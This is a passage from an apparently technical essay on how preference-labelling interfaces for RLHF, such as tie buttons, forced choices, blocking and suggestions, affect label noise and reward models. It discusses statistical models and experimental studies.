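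### A scale read backwards

The calculations so far assume that slips are random. But if a rater spends all day thinking that 1 means "B is much better" when it means "A is much better", nearly all of that rater's labels will be reversed.

If one rater in ten consistently mixes up the two options and the software assigns pairs at random, the combined data look as if 10% of all clicks were flipped. Preventing the mix-up would then help as much as collecting at least 56% more labels, a far larger benefit than preventing a few stray clicks. If the software instead gives that rater all of the day's medical questions, the reward model learns the reverse of people's preferences on medicine, and collecting more labels on other topics would not correct this.

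A reversed scale is much easier to find than scattered slips. A labeller who normally agrees with other labellers 72% of the time would agree only 28% of the time if they read the scale backwards. Stiennon and colleagues took 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool, so a labeller who made 100 comparisons in a day might share 20 of them with others. Flagging anyone who agreed on eight or fewer of those 20 would catch 92% of labellers who reversed the scale and wrongly flag about 0.3% of the rest.

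The developer can also recover the information in consistently wrong labels by reversing them. The factor (1 − 2s)² is 0 when s is one half, because the labels are then random, but it returns to 1 when s is 1. Someone who is always wrong therefore provides as much information as someone who is always right.

A preselected answer also makes slips systematic. Suppose response A is preselected and raters forget to change it on 4% of pairs. If the longer response always appears as A, it gets 52% of the votes on evenly matched pairs, and the reward model learns a length bonus of 0.08. If the software randomly decides which response appears as A, the slips favour neither response on average and have the same effect as randomly flipping 2% of the labels.

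### What happens without a tie button

The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use an extension that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds a tie parameter θ (theta), which is 1 or more. With reward scores a and b as before:

P(A preferred) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + θ exp(b))

P(B preferred) = exp(b) / (exp(b) + θ exp(a))

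P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

Rao and Kupper reasoned that people cannot sense very small differences. In their model, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, the judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below a threshold set by the parameter θ. When θ is 1, the threshold is zero and the model is ordinary Bradley–Terry. When θ is 2, two equally good responses tie a third of the time, and each wins a third of the time.

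Suppose θ is 2 and A's score is 1 higher than B's. Raters with a tie button choose A 57.6% of the time, B 15.5% and a tie 26.9%. Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that without the button, raters who would have recorded a tie pick a side at random. A then gains half of the ties, for a total of 71.0%, which ordinary Bradley–Terry converts to a reward gap of 0.90 instead of 1.

Their theorem gives the fitted gap for any true gap d:

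fitted gap = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d))]

The second term has the opposite sign to d, so the fitted gap is always too small. More data can't fix this, because the error comes from using a formula that doesn't match how people choose. The shrinkage is at most log((1 + θ²)/2θ).

| θ | Ties between equal responses | Fitted gap, true gap of 1 | Fitted gap, true gap of 3 | Upper limit on shrinkage |
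|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.90 | 2.80 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.77 | 2.54 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.58 | 2.15 | 0.96 |

Shrinkage alone is fairly harmless, though Liu, Ge and Zhu call the bias substantial. The better response still gets the higher score, and if every gap shrank by the same proportion, the developer could compensate by giving the reward more weight when training the language model. Small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones, but at θ = 2 the difference is only 10% against 7%.

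The coin tosses are a bigger problem. At θ = 2, for true reward gaps from 0 to 1, forced answers carry about a third less information about the gap than answers from a screen with a tie button. The developer would need about 50% more labels to make up the difference. Under these assumptions, a screen that prevents 2% of slips but removes the tie button leaves the developer worse off on close pairs.

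A developer who offers a tie button must also decide how to handle ties. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 language models discarded pairs with similar responses. In the example above, discarding ties leaves A with 79% of the remaining votes, and ordinary Bradley–Terry overestimates the true gap of 1 as 1.31. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives 0.90, the same as random guessing, but without the noise that guessing adds.

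### When raters break ties the same way

Raters who have to choose between two equally good responses may pick the longer one, because it looks like more work, rather than choose at random. Suppose raters would always mark such pairs as ties if they could, and that when they can't, the longer response gets 70% of the votes. The reward model then learns a length bonus of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

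That is an extreme case. At θ = 2, raters see a tie between equal responses only a third of the time, so the longer response gets 33.3% + 23.3% = 56.7% of the votes and a bonus of 0.27. At θ = 5, the bonus is 0.55. Even the smallest bonus matters, because it lets a longer response that is slightly worse score as well as a shorter one. At θ = 2, the longer response can be worse by about 0.3 before the shorter one gets most of the votes.

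As with other systematic noise, collecting more labels doesn't remove this false bonus, and neither does mathematical correction. Liu, Ge and Zhu propose a method that removes the shrinkage from data without ties, but it relies on the coin-toss assumption. Forced labels don't show which votes were ties, so a correction can't separate a preference for long answers from a habit of choosing them to break ties. Randomising the sides helps if raters break ties by picking the left-hand response, but not if they pick the longer one.

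Experiments are needed to show how people behave when they must choose. If they look harder and find a real difference, forcing a choice adds information. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators differed widely in how often they recorded ties, and that those who recorded more ties agreed less with the group's consensus. The paper suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality, but the correlation could also arise if the consensus rested on weak preferences that careful annotators declined to record.

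In the model, a tie button loses information if the raters who use it would otherwise have judged the pair carefully. It removes noise if they would have guessed, and it also removes a bias if they would have chosen by length.

### Indifference and inner conflict

A rater may hesitate because two responses don't differ in any important way, or because important considerations favour each one. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) illustrates both cases with a runaway trolley. Someone may not care whether it hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and may be unable to choose between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers. A forced choice records both cases as ordinary preferences.

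The paper models a person as having several weighted priorities. For any pair, the model adds up the weighted evidence on each side. If the total is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is large but the two sides nearly cancel, the person is conflicted.

Suppose a rater gives equal weight, 0.5 each, to honesty and kindness, and compares two replies to someone with a bad business plan. Reply A is more honest by 0.8 and reply B is kinder by 0.7. The evidence is 0.40 for A and 0.35 for B, so the total is 0.75 and the difference is 0.05. In a second pair, the replies are equally kind and A is more honest by 0.1, so the total and the difference are both 0.05. With the thresholds from one of the paper's simulations, the rater is conflicted about the first pair and indifferent to the second. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference, so it predicts a 62% chance that the rater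 picks A in both pairs.

Flanigan and Si then simulated 40 people choosing which of two candidates should receive something scarce, such as a kidney. Each person had random weights on five features. When the simulated people were undecided but had to answer, they either tossed a coin, followed the most important of their priorities that favoured one side, or picked the candidate most like themselves. A learning algorithm estimated their weights on the assumption that their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model.

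| How undecided people chose | Average loss from the learned decisions | Loss on the worst decision |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss is a share of the difference in value between the best and worst options. The losses are small on average because most decisions don't depend on the exact weights, but the pattern fits the calculations on length. Choosing similar candidates pulled the weights towards the person's own features in 35 of the 40 runs, while coin tosses pushed them in no particular direction. Losses on the worst decisions were far larger than the average, which matters if some of those decisions are important.

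The simulations also tested an option to report indecision. With moderate thresholds and 100 questions, the error in the learned weights was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. With forced choices it was 0.16, even though these simulated people followed Bradley–Terry exactly and never distorted their answers. When people could decline to choose but the algorithm discarded those answers, the error was 0.34.

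Indecision helps because a person who is torn between two candidates shows that the weighted considerations on each side are nearly equal, which narrows down the weights more than a simple preference does. It made almost no difference whether people reported indifference and conflict separately or used one option for both. A single "can't decide" button might therefore be enough for learning preferences, provided the developer uses the answers. Separate buttons could still help people who write the system's rules distinguish difficult trade-offs (conflict) from choices that don't matter (indifference).

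The gain may be smaller in practice. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, but Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might use the option to avoid thinking. The algorithm also had only five weights to find and chose each question to learn as much as possible, whereas a reward model has far more to learn from less carefully selected pairs. When the simulated people were undecided about most questions, forced choices worked better, though this assumes that people still answered exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts.

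Real people do at least express indecision. The paper codes 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation, in which each participant talked through three comparisons. Eighteen participants showed signs of indecision at least once, such as arguing back and forth or saying the choice was hard, and eight did so on two or more comparisons.

### Where tie-aware training has worked

Several projects have trained models with formulas that allow ties, but much of the evidence comes from ties that no human recorded. Liu, Ge and Zhu could not find suitable human data, so they used two language models to label ties in a set of more than 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic. The labels differed greatly between the models, with Llama 3 marking 847 ties and Qwen2 marking 3,553. Training with the tie formula did better as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose, and clearly beat ordinary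 training when all the pairs were ties. The advantage was smaller with Qwen2's ties. Language models also judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the trained system's answers.

Chen and colleagues tested ties in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For translation, they treated two translations as tied when an automatic quality measure gave them nearly equal scores. For summaries, they used a trained model to find the closest pairs. Each tied pair still had a nominal winner.

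Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse. With tie-aware versions of DPO, the model trained on the added pairs reached similar quality while staying closer to the original model. Training on ties also taught the model to recognise them. In one comparison, ordinary DPO trained only on clear preferences correctly identified 33% of tied pairs, against 72% for a tie-aware version trained on ties as well. However, accuracy on clear preferences fell from 87% to 75%, because the tie-aware version classified more of them as ties.

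The best evidence from human ties comes from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which professional annotators compared about 182,000 pairs of AI-generated videos. They could choose A, B or a tie for visual quality, motion, and fit to the request. The researchers trained two reward models under identical settings, one with ordinary Bradley–Terry and one with the tie formula at θ = 5. The ordinary model often gave tied videos quite different scores, while the tie-aware model gave most of them nearly equal scores and kept large gaps for clear wins. This supports the theory, though the tie-aware model had trained on the tied pairs and might be expected to handle them better.

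Modelling ties doesn't stop a reward model from learning other shortcuts. *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also used a tie-aware formula for video, but its data included easy comparisons between real and AI-generated clips. The model tended to pick up superficial signs that a clip was artificial and became less sensitive to small differences in quality, so the researchers had to limit how much the easy pairs could influence training.

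How raters interpret the tie button also matters. Lian and colleagues treated two videos that had both passed a quality check as tied, with half a vote for each, but did not do this for two that had failed. One failed video may show a slightly bent finger and another a person with three arms, and training the model to score them equally would teach it to ignore the difference. Raters can use a button marked "tie" to mean either "equally good" or "both bad" unless the instructions separate the two.

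None of these projects compared raters who had a tie button with raters who did not. They show that developers can use the ties that raters record, but not how raters' choices change when they can no longer choose a tie.

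## Experiments on interfaces for rating AI outputs

Several research groups have changed the interface people use to rate AI outputs and measured how the labels changed. None of these experiments isolated the effect of blocking invalid choices, which would require comparing the same interface with blocking on and off.

Most of the experiments that produced useful numbers tested interfaces that warned raters about inconsistency, helped them read the responses, or steered them towards an answer, rather than interfaces that blocked invalid choices. They give a sense of how large interface effects can be, and in some, a feature meant to improve the labels made them worse.

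### Tools that refuse entries

Crowdaq, a tool for collecting text labels, blocks invalid answers in a typical way. According to *Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection with Crowdaq* (2020), annotators cannot submit an item, or get paid for it, until it satisfies rules set by the project's organiser. A rule might require annotators to select exactly two names from a news story, or reject a selection that doesn't look like a quantity. Anyone who breaks a rule sees an error message, but an annotator who picks the wrong two names can still submit.

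*Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) describes stricter requirements for crowd workers. To stop them from skipping the context or clicking at random, the researchers made them pass a quiz on what each rating meant, then rate every turn of a conversation before they could rate the whole. As a further check, the researchers hid questions with known answers among the tasks and excluded workers who agreed with experts less than 30% of the time.

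The user study in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* is the closest thing to a test of blocking. The designers of its tool, CAL, had watched annotators type "Y" into a spreadsheet column that took only "T" or "F", and forget that one label made other categories irrelevant. CAL disables labels that the rules exclude and can fill in "Skip" where a category no longer applies. Ten employees of a technology company, only two of whom had labelled data before, used both CAL and a spreadsheet. They found CAL less mentally demanding and took no longer with it.

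However, the study's questions covered mental load, time, ease of use and preference, not label accuracy. CAL also displayed the labelling rules, offered yes/no questions to help choose a label, and let annotators look up their earlier decisions. Any of these could explain why people liked it better.

### A required entry that made people less careful

Compulsory fields are a common form of blocking, but one large randomised experiment shows how they can backfire. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers controlled which figures were wrong. Some participants only had to flag an error, while others also had to supply the correct figure.

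People who had to supply a correction accepted more of the wrong figures. The researchers had predicted this because survey respondents are known to avoid answers that lead to follow-up questions. Bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than any other trait the researchers measured, and sceptics caught errors more reliably.

The compulsory field ensured that every flagged error came with a correction, but it also led people to flag fewer errors. The data did not show which errors had gone unflagged, and every omission favoured the AI system's suggestion, so in preference-labelling terms the block added systematic noise.

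The same thing could easily happen on an RLHF screen that asks for a written reason only when the rater records a tie, reports a faulty item, or prefers a response with lower scores. Raters can avoid the extra typing by picking a winner or nudging a score. A developer who wants reasons would be safer asking for them after every choice, or after a random sample of choices, so that the extra work doesn't depend on the answer.

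If anything, I expect the problem to be worse for judging which of two poems is better than for checking emissions figures, because a rater who picks the easier answer is less likely to feel that it is wrong.

### A warning about inconsistency

Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested FARPLS, a screen that warned raters when they contradicted themselves. Participants watched pairs of videos of a robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin, and chose the better performance. Half of the 42 participants used FARPLS, and half used a plain screen with two videos. Everyone judged 105 different pairs, plus ten unannounced repeats.

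If a rater gave the same answer to a repeated pair, FARPLS showed a message praising their care. If the answers differed, it showed a message asking whether they were tired and suggesting a break. The message didn't identify the pair or offer a chance to fix either answer. This is a weak form of warning because it addresses the rater's attention but leaves the suspect label in the data.

Participants gave the same answer to repeated pairs 79% of the time on the plain screen and 89% with FARPLS. They took longer with FARPLS, averaging 1,877 seconds compared with 1,350 on the plain screen.

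A rough calculation suggests that these two effects nearly cancel. If each answer is a choice between two videos, the formula applied earlier to the summary labels gives a 12% chance that a rater departs from their usual preference on the plain screen, and a 6% chance with FARPLS. On evenly split pairs, each FARPLS label would then give about 34% more information. Since each label took 39% longer, an hour of rating would have produced about as much information on either screen.

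It is also unclear whether the messages contributed to the improvement, because Lyu and colleagues didn't test each part of the interface separately. FARPLS also marked key moments in the videos, such as collisions, and showed charts of unusual features. It presented pairs with obvious differences first, so some of the repeated pairs may have been easier. People who spend longer on a pair may also remember their first answer better. The study didn't train a reward model on the labels.

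A rater can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always picking the longer response. There is some evidence, though, that FARPLS users noticed more of what happened. Of the 21 people who used the plain screen, 18 overlooked how much power the robot used and 14 overlooked the force of its grip or collisions. FARPLS displayed such features on the screen.

But displaying a feature can also change how much weight raters give it. One participant said he would turn to lesser features such as power use when he couldn't choose between two videos on his main criteria. If many raters do this, the features displayed will determine how they break ties.

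### Help with reading and comparing

The best evidence on comparing AI-written text comes from *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Its interface uses a language model to split each response into short claims. It fades the claims that seem less relevant to the question and draws lines between similar claims in the two responses. Raters can still read the full text, and the interface doesn't block them from choosing either response.

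The researchers recruited 160 people, each of whom compared five pairs on a plain screen and five with DxHF. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the label in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. Accuracy was 61.6% on the plain screen and 66.3% with DxHF, but each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. Among participants who were not fully certain of their answers, the improvement was 6.4 points.

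With five comparisons per person, a rise of 4.7 points is about one extra correct answer for every four people. This gain matters because accuracy on the plain screen was not far above the 50% that guessing would achieve. By the same rough formula as before, the labels from DxHF carry nearly twice as much information, which would easily outweigh the extra 18 seconds on any pair that normally takes a minute. By comparison, preventing every slip at a rate of 2% was equivalent to collecting only about 8.5% more labels.

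However, the estimate is based on only ten pairs of responses, so even one wrong reference label could noticeably change it. The reference labels are also noisy. If 17% of them were wrong at random, as the agreement figures for the summary project implied, the true improvement would be about seven points. If the errors weren't random, the improvement could partly reflect a bias that the language model shares with the people who made the original labels.

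Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the model's choice of which claims to fade may introduce its own bias. They also say that the screen is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence. One participant warned that a rater could study the claims closely and miss the overall impression of the text. For the goldfish poem, a list of claims would leave out most of what makes one version better.

In a follow-up with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full screen, 65.7% without the lines between claims, and 63% without the fading. Each version had only 108 answers, so the differences from the full screen amount to about one and four answers. The main experiment had 800 answers per screen, which is enough to detect a substantial aid to judgement. It would probably miss the benefit of preventing slips, because a test of that would need roughly 11,000 answers per group.

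An earlier pilot at Google, *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), had a less encouraging result. The researchers interviewed six trained raters who had used the same screen for at least six months to pick the best of five summaries. They asked about the screen's problems, then built a new one with more readable text, where clicking a word highlighted it everywhere in the article and the summaries.

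The raters judged 500 documents on each screen, with three raters per document. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46. If raters spread their choices evenly over the five summaries, two raters picked the same one about 57% of the time, down from 67%.

The new screen may not have caused the drop in kappa, because the task changed as well. Raters now ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked, which took longer and required more thought. They were also new to the screen, and kappa had recovered to 0.52 by the last 100 documents. A developer who tests a new screen for only a few days may therefore reject one that would have worked well once raters had practised.

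All six raters said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may feel obliged to praise a new tool. This is a good reason to log what raters do instead of relying on their opinions, especially since many interface studies report satisfaction more prominently than accuracy.

In the logs, how often raters changed their top choice was also significantly related to how well they agreed, and the researchers interpret switching as a sign of uncertainty. A screen that locks the first click would remove this signal and prevent raters from correcting a slip.

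### Screens that suggest an answer

An interface designer who wants higher agreement can get it most easily by telling everyone what to say. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) showed how strong this effect can be. They recruited 410 people to label quotes from community discussions, mainly about health and vaccination in New York. Five people judged each quote and could give it several labels. Some participants saw no suggestions, while others saw labels proposed by a language model, either as text or already highlighted among the options.

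Without help, a majority of annotators applied only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With its suggestions on the screen, a majority applied 81% to 87%. The share that all five annotators applied rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the effect.

The suggestions also changed the apparent findings. Without them, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal reason for getting vaccinated, with 4 quotes, but with text suggestions it had 19. The annotators felt more confident with suggestions but weren't faster.

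These were matters of interpretation, so GPT-4 may have been right about some of the quotes. Agreement between people doesn't show whether it was, because people who copy the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the labels it had influenced, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and unwarranted labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. An RLHF developer who shows raters the response that the reward model scores highest would have the same problem, and could mistake the raters' deference for proof that the reward model works.

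A block can help here. *RITE* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents whose tools return faulty information, asked people to check the labels that an automatic system had given to 100 runs. They first answered two yes/no questions without seeing the labels. The screen locked their answers before revealing the labels. People could then say whether they agreed with the labels, and they agreed with 84% on one question and 89% on the other.

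This is real mistake-proofing because it makes one kind of error impossible without ruling out any honest answer. It works because the designer knows exactly which error to prevent: the automatic label influencing the blind one. The lock should take effect only after the rater has had a chance to undo a slip.

Showing raters a number doesn't always sway them. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's total reward shown above it. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most preferred the clip with the lower total, because a robot can score well and still look clumsy. But the instructions discouraged ties and offered the number as a reference for close pairs. Raters who follow this advice all break ties in the same direction, which is the systematic error described in the models of forced choice.

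### Changing the layout or the question

The design of a screen can change people's answers even when it doesn't suggest one. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to one of five versions of a task in which they labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All versions covered the same 3,000 tweets and used the same definitions.

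| Layout | Posts labelled hate speech | Posts labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per post, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per post, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All posts for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All posts for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

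People applied both labels least often when they could do everything on one screen. This layout is probably the usual one, since it takes the fewest clicks. When people went through all the posts twice, they applied each label less often if it came in the second round, perhaps because they were tired.

The differences also affected models trained on the labels. On a test set that combined all five versions, a model trained on the one-screen labels identified offensive posts with 77.2% accuracy (averaged over offensive and inoffensive posts), compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. For hate speech, the one-screen model was in the middle of the range. Kern and colleagues had no independent standard for which posts were hateful, so they couldn't say which layout produced the most accurate labels.

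Changes in layout can complicate any test of blocking. Suppose a developer replaces a single form with a series of screens, each of which requires an answer before the next appears. If the labels change, the cause could be the required answers or the separate screens. A fair test would keep the layout the same and only switch the block on or off.

The form of the question matters too. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data in two ways. In one task, they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and picked the better one or neither. Two students judged each pair, and the same students did both tasks at different times.

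The study found little difference in reliability between comparisons and ratings, although developers often assume that comparisons are more reliable. Two students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs when they compared the responses directly, and on 54% when the researchers inferred the verdict from separate ratings. After correction for chance, agreement was almost equal, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.38.

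The same student's verdicts matched across the two tasks only 60% of the time. Switching tasks changed a student's answers about as much as asking someone else did. The change of format can't explain all of this inconsistency, because people also change their minds. In the study of AI memory described earlier, raters who repeated an identical task after three days gave the same answer 68% of the time.

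Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the tasks. Students named opposite winners on only 12% of pairs. This is a rough estimate of how often a screen would refuse a choice if it blocked any that contradicted the rater's own scores. Raters who score and choose on the same screen would presumably contradict themselves less than students who did the two tasks at different times. But if the screen also counted a tie as a contradiction, it could refuse many honest answers.

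Only about a quarter of the pairs on which students strongly disagreed in one format also caused strong disagreement in the other. A developer who removes "ambiguous" pairs may therefore be removing pairs that were poorly suited to one question format.

### Labels that fit the formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's choices match the formula the training algorithm assumes. Their participants compared short clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching its destination.

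Two natural ways to score a clip are partial return, which adds up the points earned during the clip, and regret, which measures how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from its destination and picks up two coins, while another makes three moves straight towards it. The first has a partial return of −1 and the second −3, so the first is better by that measure. But the first vehicle now has six more moves left to make than the second, and its detour has lost it 4 points overall, so the second is better by regret.

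Either score can go into the Bradley–Terry formula. If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, its results will be wrong even when people label carefully. The researchers tried three ways to make people's judgments match the algorithm's assumption: displaying the relevant score beside each clip, training people to calculate it, and rewording the question. Each experiment had a randomly assigned control group.

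| Change to the task | People (changed/control) | Did choices fit the intended formula better? | Did the algorithm learn a better reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people on partial return | 10/10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Trained people on regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained on partial return, then used a new game | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
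| Trained on regret, then used a new game | 10/10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" | 9/9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Asked which path reflected "better decision-making" | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the score worked, but developers can only do this when they already know the right reward function, and then they don't need to ask people. Training is more practical, though people who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to bring people closer to one formula brought them significantly closer to another.

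This experiment has an advantage over the others because the researchers had taught everyone the points system. They therefore knew the right answer and could check whether a vehicle trained on the labels played the game well. In most cases, labels that fitted the formula better produced better play.

The exceptions show that labels that fit the formula more closely don't always produce a more accurate reward function. People trained on partial return gave labels that matched the formula much more closely, yet the algorithm learned a worse reward function from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem, in which several different reward functions can explain the same choices. In the new game, training on regret led to better play without a measurable improvement in fit. A developer who looked only at fit would have been misled in both cases, though neither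 result is very firm, because each group had ten people and the researchers compared the learning curves by eye.

The partial return and regret formulas differ only when people judge a sequence of actions. They are equivalent for a single answer from a language model, which is what most RLHF raters compare, so the experiment is more relevant to AI agents that work through many steps.

In the control groups, people's choices already fitted the regret formula fairly well without training. A developer could therefore keep the ordinary question and change the formula rather than trying to change how people choose, much as a tie-aware formula lets raters keep their tie button.

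## Experiments on forcing people to choose

A labelling screen without a "tie", "skip" or "don't know" button blocks those choices, just as an inactive Submit button blocks a blank form. In the models of forced choice, the effect on the labels depended on whether raters then compared the responses more carefully, guessed or picked the longer response.

Economists and psychologists have tested the effect of forcing people to choose by offering them similar choices with and without the option not to choose. Participants compared headsets, gambles and pictures of dots, so the results apply to AI answers only by analogy.

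### Choosing a headset

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) asked in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* whether people contradict themselves less when they don't have to choose. They retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, couldn't decide between them and bought neither, though he would happily have bought one if it had been the only one there. Someone forced to choose in that position may pick one encyclopedia today and the other tomorrow.

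The researchers ran two laboratory experiments at the University of St Andrews with five similarly priced headsets that were hard to compare. The wireless one, for example, came from a lesser-known brand. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, while the other could also select "I'm not choosing now".

At the end, the software drew one menu for each person, who then made a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they chose. Winners who switched from an earlier choice lost £4 in the first experiment and £6 in the second. Winners who had deferred lost only £1 or 50p, so someone who was unsure could defer at little cost.

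The main measure was whether people reversed their choices. Someone who picks headset A from a menu that includes B, and later picks B from a menu that includes A, has made a reversal. The table shows the share of people who made none. The lottery experiment, which came between the two headset experiments, used a slightly different measure, the share of people whose choices between pairs contained no cycles.

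| Experiment | Had to choose | Could defer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headsets, first experiment | 55% | 69% | 0.075 |
| Headsets, second experiment | 60% | 74% | 0.170 |
| Headsets, both experiments | 57% | 71% | 0.018 |
| Lotteries | 21% | 27% | 0.368 |

The gap was 14 points in both headset experiments. Neither experiment reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance alone, but with the two combined, a gap this large would appear less than 2% of the time if forcing people to choose had no effect.

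Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 people from the first experiment for deferring on a menu with only one headset, which meant risking £1 to postpone a decision with one possible outcome. These exclusions came only from the group that could defer, so they might have made that group look more careful than it was. But when the researchers included these people in a supplementary analysis, along with a few who had seemed to choose at random, the combined gap grew slightly, to 56% against 72%.

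A more serious problem is that people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred on nearly half of their menus. Someone choosing at random from all 26 menus would almost never avoid a reversal, but someone choosing at random from only the menus answered by people who could defer would avoid one about 10% of the time. Subtracting these chance rates leaves scores of 0.570 for people who had to choose and 0.609 for those who could defer, a gap of only 0.039.

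That correction is probably too large, because it gives no credit to people who answered only one menu. If we exclude the eight people who deferred on all of their menus, or all but one or two, and repeat the subtraction, the gap is about seven points.

The difference also looks small as a share of choices. Making everyone's choices consistent would require discarding 0.88 choices per person in the group that had to choose, or 3.4% of the total, and 0.65 per person in the other group, or about 3% of the choices people actually made.

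These results don't necessarily contradict those of Hui and Berberich, whose workers were more consistent when they had to pick the better of two web pages, because the two studies measured consistency differently. Hui and Berberich counted recorded ties, whereas Costa-Gomes and colleagues ignored deferrals and checked only the choices people made.

The lottery experiment gave the weakest result. At the University of Alicante, 250 people compared six lotteries, two at a time, with the same average payout but different risks. The option to defer made no significant difference overall. Among people who had the option, 38% of those who used it avoided cycles, compared with 20% of those who didn't. This doesn't show that deferring helped, because people decided for themselves whether to defer, and those who did made fewer choices that could contradict each other.

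### Who benefits from being able to wait

Participants in the headset experiments also completed a personality questionnaire with statements such as "I delay deciding". Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared the most indecisive third with the most decisive third. Among decisive people, 70% of those who had to choose made no reversals, compared with 72% of those who could defer. Among indecisive people, 47% of those who had to choose made no reversals, compared with 78% of those who could defer.

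Almost the whole effect therefore came from people who find decisions hard. This makes sense if forcing a choice causes trouble only when a preference is unsettled. The exact figures are uncertain, though, because each group had only 40 to 57 people. A developer who tests a rating screen only on confident, experienced raters might see no benefit from a "can't decide" button that would help other raters.

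Practice also reduced the effect. For people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu. Excluding everyone's first five menus narrowed the gap between the groups from 14 points to 8. Participants were probably working out what they wanted from a headset. RLHF raters have less chance to do this, because the next pair of answers is usually about a different topic.

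### Telling a tie from indecision

Even people who know what they prefer can give misleading answers if they have to name a winner. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, gives the example of three residents choosing between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, while Basel and Cora like both plans equally. If everyone must name one plan, Basel and Cora may both say "playground", which then wins by two votes to one even though nobody prefers it. If they each decide by tossing a coin, this happens a quarter of the time. A majority vote among three raters can likewise choose a response that none of them prefers.

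Gerasimou's experiment let people tick more than one option. Each of 138 participants saw 50 menus of gift-card pairs and at the end received an item from one menu. Participants who had ticked everything on that menu got an item at random. Those who had ticked only some items could choose freely among them, but lost money if they switched to an item they hadn't ticked. Ticking everything therefore made sense only for people who didn't mind which item they got.

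When a menu had two items, people ticked both 16% of the time. The choices of 100 participants came reasonably close to following a stable ranking. Of these participants, 83% had at least one tie in their ranking, and they averaged more than three ties.

However, someone who was unable to compare the items could also give two ticks. A later version of the work, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, used both forced-choice and free-choice treatments to separate preference, indifference and indecision.

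In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on a dictionary's "word of the day". One gamble, for example, paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. In one half of the experiment, people could say that they preferred one gamble, ranked the two exactly the same (indifference), or didn't know (indecision). In the other half, they saw the same pairs but had to choose one of the two gambles.

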